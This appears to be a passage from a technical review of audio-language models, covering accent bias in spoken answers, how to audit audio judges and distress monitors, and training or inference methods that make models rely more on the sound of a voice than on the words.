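### When the voice should make no difference

A system can also respond to a voice when it shouldn't. Two people who ask the same question in different accents should get equally useful answers. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Voice Behind the Words* with 40 questions, each asked in six English accents, in a male and a female voice, and with and without hesitations. They used voice cloning to keep the wording the same, and collected 2,880 answers from three models.

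Differences in answer quality between accents appeared under some measures but not others. When Gemini 3 Flash rated each written answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, without knowing the accent, the differences weren't significant (p = 0.33). When it compared answers in pairs, those given to Eastern European voices won 142 times and lost 192 times. Eighteen people, who picked the best and worst of four answers at a time, ranked the answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly below those to American ones. They ranked the answers to Indian voices highest, so accents from outside Britain and America didn't all receive lower-ranked answers.

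The answers were all polite, but the weaker ones were shorter and vaguer, which a customer would be unlikely to notice without seeing what others received. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) reports a related difference in answer length for one of these models, LFM2-Audio. The model gave Eastern European women 18 fewer words on average than Eastern European men, but gave American women 11 more than American men.

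The cause of this difference is less certain. Each accent had only one male and one female voice, so a quirk of one speaker or of the voice cloning could look like an effect of accent. LFM2-Audio may also have given less helpful answers to some accents partly because it misunderstood the questions. Its word error rate was 57.4% when transcribing the Eastern European voices, which received its least helpful answers, and 15.1% for the southern British voices, which received its most helpful. The other two models transcribed all the accents about equally well.

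When asked directly, the three models named the accent correctly only 19.4% of the time, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing. If accent affected their answers, it did so even though they mostly couldn't identify it. Text dominance therefore doesn't protect against this kind of bias, and asking models to name accents won't detect it.

The model gpt-realtime reported pain in speakers who had rated their pain as low. A monitor could make the same kind of mistake by raising alarms about harmless voices.

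### What an audit should contain

An audit of a judge or monitor has to check that the model's verdict changes when the relevant sound changes and stays the same when anything else changes. The studies so far suggest the following tests.

- **Same words, different voice.** Use pairs in which the correct verdict differs, and count a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. A judge that uses only the words gets 50% of single recordings but 0% of pairs. Running the judge on the transcripts as well, as in Mangla's words-only null test, shows how much it gains from the sound.
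- **Same words and manner, different speaker.** Vary accent, age and gender, with several speakers for each, and check that scores and alarm rates hold steady. Ratings from 1 to 5 may be too coarse for this, so include direct comparisons by people.
- **Wrong text.** If the judge will see transcripts, labels or customer notes, make some of them false, and try them at different places in the prompt.
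- **Order and ties.** Present every pair in both orders, and include pairs with no better recording.
- **Human listeners.** Have people judge the same recordings, and let them decide which clips are clear enough to use. A test built from clips that a model approved, as most of Mangla's were, will flatter similar models.

A monitor needs further tests because the calls it is meant to catch are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 callers are under coercion, and a monitor catches 8 of them but also flags 5% of ordinary calls. It will raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms will be real. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A discreet review by staff has little downside, but blocking a payment or sending police could harm the caller. The audit should therefore use real telephone audio, include quiet distress as well as panic, and report missed cases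 and false alarms separately.

The results apply only to the set-up that the auditors tested, so a new model version, prompt or recording format calls for a new audit. Gemini 3 Flash's judgments of speakers went from good to useless when the file format changed. *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-Choice Evaluation* (2025) found that reordering or rewording the answer options changed the results of four audio models.

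## Can the reliance on words be reduced?

Retraining can greatly reduce the reliance on words, at least in open models and for the kinds of question the training data covers. In the best-known result, it raised Audio Flamingo 3's score on VoxParadox from 17% to 65%. Methods that don't change a model's weights have had smaller or less reliable effects. A written description of the voice also helps, but much more when it comes from outside the model.

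### Sending more of the sound to the language model

Most audio-language models use only the output of the encoder's last layer. Pitch, volume and speed are easier to read from earlier layers, so Pang and colleagues built a component, the *Prompt-Conditioned Layer Mixer*, that also passes on output from some of those layers. It adjusts the mix of layers depending on the question.

1. The encoder processes the recording, and the mixer takes the output $H^{(l)}$ of five layers: the 5th, 15th, 25th, 30th and last.
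2. Each layer has its own projector $P^{(l)}$, which converts that output to the language model's format.
3. A small text model, BERT, encodes the prompt. A small network turns the result into five positive weights $\alpha_l$ that add up to 1.
4. The mixer adds the converted outputs in those proportions:

$$\tilde{Z} = \sum_{l} \alpha_l\, P^{(l)}\left(H^{(l)}\right)$$

5. The language model receives $\tilde{Z}$ instead of the last layer's output.

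For a question about pitch, for example, most of the weight could go to the 5th layer, and for a question about what someone said, it could go to the last. The blend is no longer than the original sequence, so the language model has no extra tokens to process.

Pang and colleagues kept the encoder frozen. They trained the projectors and the weighting network first, then the language model, on about 1.3 million examples that included nothing from VoxParadox. Finally they applied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. The loss is

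$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is the recording and question, $y^+$ the right answer, $y^-$ a wrong one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of it. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the right answer by a wider margin than the frozen copy does.

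The training pairs don't quite teach the model to prefer the sound over what the words imply, although the paper presents this step as doing so. The wrong answer in each pair is picked at random from the other options, and most of the recordings come from VoxCeleb2, whose speakers make no planted claims about their voices.

The ablation separates the three ingredients. All scores are percentages.

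| Training | Audio Flamingo 3: VoxParadox | MMSU, paralinguistic | MMSU, all | Qwen2-Audio: VoxParadox | MMSU, paralinguistic | MMSU, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 37.7 | 51.4 | 14.9 | 34.4 | 50.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 34.8 | 44.8 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 49.4 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 40.3 | 45.6 | 47.1 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning and mixer | 60.0 | 54.1 | 50.0 | 68.7 | 65.2 | 53.3 |
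| All three | 65.2 | 54.8 | 50.6 | 72.3 | 63.3 | 55.4 |

Before DPO, Audio Flamingo 3 gained 43 points, 17 from ordinary fine-tuning and 25 from the mixer. Qwen2-Audio gained more from fine-tuning (31 points) than from the mixer (23). DPO added another 4 or 5 points when used with the mixer, but slightly lowered Qwen2-Audio's score without it.

In Qwen2-Audio, the mixer added an average of 47 points beyond fine-tuning on the four tasks that compare pitch, volume, speed or vocal range, and 7 points on the other six. One would expect this gap if the encoder's later layers lose this kind of information. But in Audio Flamingo 3, the mixer helped about as much on the other tasks as on these four, so recovering lost pitch and volume can't be the whole explanation. The ablation also doesn't include a mixer with fixed weights, so it is unclear whether adjusting the blend to the question matters.

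VoxParadox somewhat overstates these models' ability because Pang and colleagues made the training examples for the comparison tasks with the same signal processing as the benchmark. The fully trained Qwen2-Audio got 98% of the volume items and all of the pitch and vocal-range items right, while people got 69%, 88% and 82% respectively. A computer may measure loudness better than a person does, but this model had also been trained on exactly these alterations.

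MMSU is a fairer test because its recordings are different. Gains of 17 and 29 points on its paralinguistic questions show that the models learned something about voices in general. But MMSU has tasks of the same ten kinds as VoxParadox, so the gains don't show that this learning transfers to new kinds of judgement.

The overall MMSU scores understate the decline on other questions because they include the paralinguistic ones. Audio Flamingo 3's total fell by only about 1 point, and Pang and colleagues describe the trade-off as limited. But if its score on the paralinguistic questions rose by 17 points, its score on the rest must have fallen. That fall would be about 10 points if paralinguistic questions made up a third of the benchmark.

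Adding a second encoder is another way to preserve the sound. The FAS model, from Huang and colleagues, runs Whisper alongside MingTok-Audio, an encoder from speech synthesis that keeps acoustic detail. It shortens both outputs, keeps the positions with the strongest signal and uses two learned queries to extract information from what remains. A small classifier then picks one of seven emotions.

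On the CASE conflict clips, FAS beat the same team's classifier on Whisper features by 12 points, although MingTok-Audio alone got only 29.2% right. On three other datasets that FAS hadn't trained on, none with deliberate conflict, it scored within about 3 points of the Whisper classifier and below it on two. The second pathway therefore seems to help mainly when the words and voice conflict. But FAS only classifies emotions, and a conversational model with the same two encoders could still learn to use only one of them.

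### Retraining the layers where the sound fades

The language model may also fail to use sound that reaches it intact. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) measured how much models gain from a recording beyond its words, then retrained two of the models to increase that gain.

They took 13,707 items from six existing benchmarks and gave each item to the models in several forms, including the original recording, a Whisper transcript, the two together, and a synthetic voice reading the transcript. Two differences in accuracy estimate the *recording gain*:

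$$S = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{recording}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{synthetic reading}}$$

$$H = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{transcript and recording}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{transcript}}$$

The synthetic reading doesn't help when the question is whether the speaker is male or female, because the test averages over one male and one female voice. $S$ is confounded by differences between natural and synthetic speech, and $H$ by how a model combines text with audio. A gain in both measures is more convincing than a gain in one, although both rely on the same transcript and share its errors.

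Peng and colleagues sorted 78 of the 92 tasks into three groups by where the evidence for the answer is found. For *lexical* tasks, the words are usually enough. *Attribute* tasks concern properties of the whole recording, such as the speaker's emotion or age. *Structure* tasks concern patterns within the recording, such as which word the speaker stressed. The other 14 tasks mix these kinds of evidence.

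| Model | Lexical accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Structure accuracy | Attribute $S$ | Structure $S$ | Attribute $H$ | Structure $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, average | 76.9% | 46.7% | 33.5% | 9.8 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-4 12B, original | 78.3% | 34.7% | 35.4% | −0.4 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-4 12B, retrained | 79.1% | 53.6% | 66.2% | 12.6 | 29.6 | 15.7 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, original | 83.4% | 56.7% | 34.0% | 18.3 | 1.8 | 14.9 | 2.7 |
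| Qwen2.5-Omni, retrained | 83.7% | 69.5% | 78.4% | 30.3 | 38.9 | 28.9 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2% | 75.3% | 75.4% | 27.7 | 26.4 | 23.8 | 22.6 |

On structure tasks, the 19 open models scored an average of only about 3 points higher with the recording than with the transcript alone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored over 20 points higher. The difference in this gain accounts for roughly half of Gemini's lead on structure tasks and somewhat more than half on attribute tasks.

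Peng and colleagues retrained two models with different designs. Qwen2.5-Omni has a separate audio encoder, while Gemma-4 12B feeds short frames of the waveform straight into the language model. In both, probes could recover many acoustic cues from the early layers of the language model but did worse in the layers that followed. The researchers trained LoRA adapters in those following layers (10 to 25 of Gemma's 48 and 2 to 11 of Qwen's 28) on 103,878 questions about 219 hours of audio.

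Training a model to attend to sound can make it worse at following what people say. To prevent this, the researchers added a *content anchor*, 16,000 questions mostly about what the words mean, on which the retrained model should answer as the original did:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_\theta\right)$$

The first term rewards right answers to the acoustic questions. The second measures how far the new answer probabilities $p_\theta$ on the anchor questions differ from the original ones $p_{\text{base}}$, with $\lambda = 16$. Lexical accuracy fell by 10.5 points in Gemma and 5.6 in Qwen without the anchor, but rose slightly on average with it. Three of the four gains in attribute and structure accuracy were only 1 to 5 points smaller with the anchor than without it, and the fourth was larger.

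The rough position of the layers mattered more than the exact choice. Adapters in the selected range of layers worked much better than adapters in the last third of either model. They worked about as well as adapters in every layer, with roughly a third as many trainable weights.

The training questions copied the formats of 34 of the evaluation tasks, though not their recordings, so the models could have improved just by learning the formats. Peng and colleagues tested this by switching the adapter on only at the audio positions, or only at the text positions, which hold the question and answer. In Gemma, the audio positions alone recovered 76% of the improvement on attribute tasks and 57% on structure tasks, while the text positions alone recovered 22% and 33%. Qwen's results were similar on attribute tasks (68% and 27%), but on structure tasks each setting recovered only about a third.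 Except on Qwen's structure tasks, most of the improvement seems to come from a change in how the models process sound.

The training transferred unevenly to new formats. A version of Gemma trained without any questions about gender or stressed words still improved at both, with about 60% of the usual rise in $S$. But on seven tasks about emotion and sarcasm in conversation, which had no matching training questions, Gemma lost 4.1 points on average and Qwen gained 4.3. These tasks most resemble a real phone call. Both models also got about 15 points worse at counting the turns in a dialogue.

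### Changing the computation without training

*Back-patching* copies what a model has computed about the audio in a late layer into an earlier one. *Who Wins the Conflict?* applies it to audio-language models, in disputes over which words someone said. The researchers ran the model once and saved its states at the audio positions in a late layer $s$. They then ran it again and overwrote the states at the same positions in an earlier layer $d$:

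$$h^{(d)}_{\text{audio}} \leftarrow h^{(s)}_{\text{audio}}, \qquad d < s$$

The idea is that late layers hold speech in a form closer to text, so a copy of the speech from an early layer should influence the answer more relative to the written transcript. Averaged over eight languages, the share of answers that followed the recording rose from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox.

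The intervention probably didn't just make Qwen2-Audio answer at random. Random answers would also push it towards 50%, since there are two options, but its accuracy stayed at 92% when recording and transcript agreed. The method is fragile, though. On natural recordings, Qwen2-Audio gained 13 points and Ultravox only 2. The researchers also chose the layers separately for each language and type of change. When they used one pair of layers throughout, Qwen2-Audio's average gain shrank from 16 points to 6, and its English results got worse.

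Banerjee and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in Qwen2-Audio. They rebuilt 300 English items with newly synthesised speech and used the published layers. Back-patching corrected 14 answers and spoiled 12, which raised the share that followed the recording from 20.7% to 21.3%. They compare this with the original gain of 16 points, but that figure covers all eight languages. The original gain for English was 10 points, still well outside the replication's 95% interval of −2.7 to +4.0. They suspect that the best layers depend on the particular recordings. If so, developers would have to search for new layers whenever the voices changed.

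Their other approach, *attention knockout*, weakens the text's influence instead. In layers 10 to 21, they blocked each new token of Qwen2-Audio's free-form answer from attending to the false written claim.

| | Named the claimed trait | Named the trait in the voice | Accuracy when the claim was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, no block | 100% | 0% | 77% |
| Emotion, middle layers blocked | 38% | 50% | 90% |
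| Gender, no block | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| Gender, middle layers blocked | 43% | 57% | 100% |

The test sets were small, so the 95% intervals for the two reduced rates are wide (21% to 57% and 27% to 61%), but both are well below the original 100%. The block did no visible harm when the claim was true.

When Banerjee and colleagues blocked every position after the claim, text dominance in multiple choice fell from 98% to 15% for emotion and from 93% to 28% for gender, though accuracy fell as already described. This result contradicts their conclusion that the repair works only in free-form answers. They based that conclusion on blocking the answer position alone, which changed nothing in multiple choice.

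Neither method can help much when a caller says "nothing is wrong" while crying. Knockout needs a separate stretch of text to block, but spoken words and tone of voice occupy the same audio positions. Back-patching strengthens everything at those positions, including the words. Knockout also blocks a claim whether or not it is true, and Banerjee and colleagues didn't test it on unclear recordings where the model should follow a reliable note.

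### Writing down what is in the sound

If a model uses text more readily than sound, it could first turn the sound into text. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this called Omni-Catalyst. The model describes each picture or sound in writing, then answers with both the description and the original input available. This raised scores by an average of 7.3 points across seven models.

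The gains were largest for speech. On OmniBench, whose questions require both a picture and a recording, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on speech items rose from 39.6% to 52.5%. Letting the model reconsider its first answer raised accuracy only to 40.0%, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Discarding the original input and keeping only the description made results worse. Accurate audio descriptions from the dataset raised overall accuracy by 13 points, while the model's own descriptions raised it by at most 8.

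None of this work tests what happens when the words and the voice conflict, and the gains on speech may come largely from the words. A model that describes a recording of someone talking will probably write down much of what they said. That could improve its answers to most questions but make text dominance worse. Adding a transcript similarly made Qwen2.5-Omni worse at naming the emotion in neutral sentences.

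In Mangla's phone calls, the action did depend on the voice. Giving Gemini 3.7 Flash both an accurate description and a stated rule more than doubled its success on emotional calls that originally had no rule. Its own descriptions, which were milder, barely helped. Further comparisons suggest that the intensity missing from those descriptions is important. Replacing a bare emotion label with a full description, which included how strongly the caller expressed the emotion, added another 7 to 18 points on emotional calls, depending on the model and input. An irrelevant note changed nothing, so the gains didn't come merely from longer prompts.

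With the description alone, a text-only model scored 76%, more than any audio system scored unaided. A cascade with a good written description of the voice therefore looks attractive, but such a description is hard to get from a real call. When Mangla gave a cascade a transcriber that tags emotion and background sounds, the cascade gained only 6 points from the audio, with an interval that reaches down to zero.

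### Better listening, or distrust of the words?

A model could score higher on conflict tests without getting better at hearing the voice. In VoxParadox, the speaker's claim is always false, so a model could reject it and guess among the remaining options. It would get every gender item right, since those have two options, and a third of the items in the other nine tasks, for a total of 40%.

Audio Flamingo 3 scored 34.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 40.3% after fine-tuning and DPO, so those totals alone couldn't rule out a habit of distrusting the speaker's words. The mixer's scores of 60.0% and 65.2% are too high for such a habit to explain. The fully trained mixer also chose the speaker's claim on 22.6% of all items, about two thirds of the 34.8% it got wrong. That share would be one third if its errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, so it apparently still tends to follow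 the words. The training data was also unlikely to teach distrust, because the speakers made no planted false claims.

Fine-tuning on conflicting audio and text carries a greater risk. Peng and colleagues note that it has sometimes lowered accuracy when the two agree. Warnings in a prompt can also backfire. One warning made MOSS-Audio answer "no" more often without making it more accurate.

A few controls would distinguish the two explanations.

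| Test after training | If the model listens better | If it only distrusts the words |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers make true claims about their voices | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls |
| The same clips play backwards | Accuracy rises | Little change |
| A synthetic voice reads the same words | The original recording gains an advantage | Little change in the advantage |
| Callers make ordinary requests calmly | No extra false alarms | More false alarms |

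Pang and colleagues played clips backwards to the original models but report no such results for the retrained ones. Running that test on the retrained models, and adding speakers who tell the truth, would show how much of the improvement on VoxParadox comes from using the sound of the voice. *Beyond the Transcript* includes the synthetic-voice comparison, and the rise in both recording gains is the best evidence so far that training can make a model use more of the sound.

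But its benchmarks don't deliberately set the words against the voice. A model may use pitch and emotion well when the words give no information about them, but still follow the words when they contradict the voice. Before retraining, Qwen2.5-Omni got only 8% of VoxParadox right. Peng and colleagues have released the adapters, so anyone can check whether the retrained version does better.
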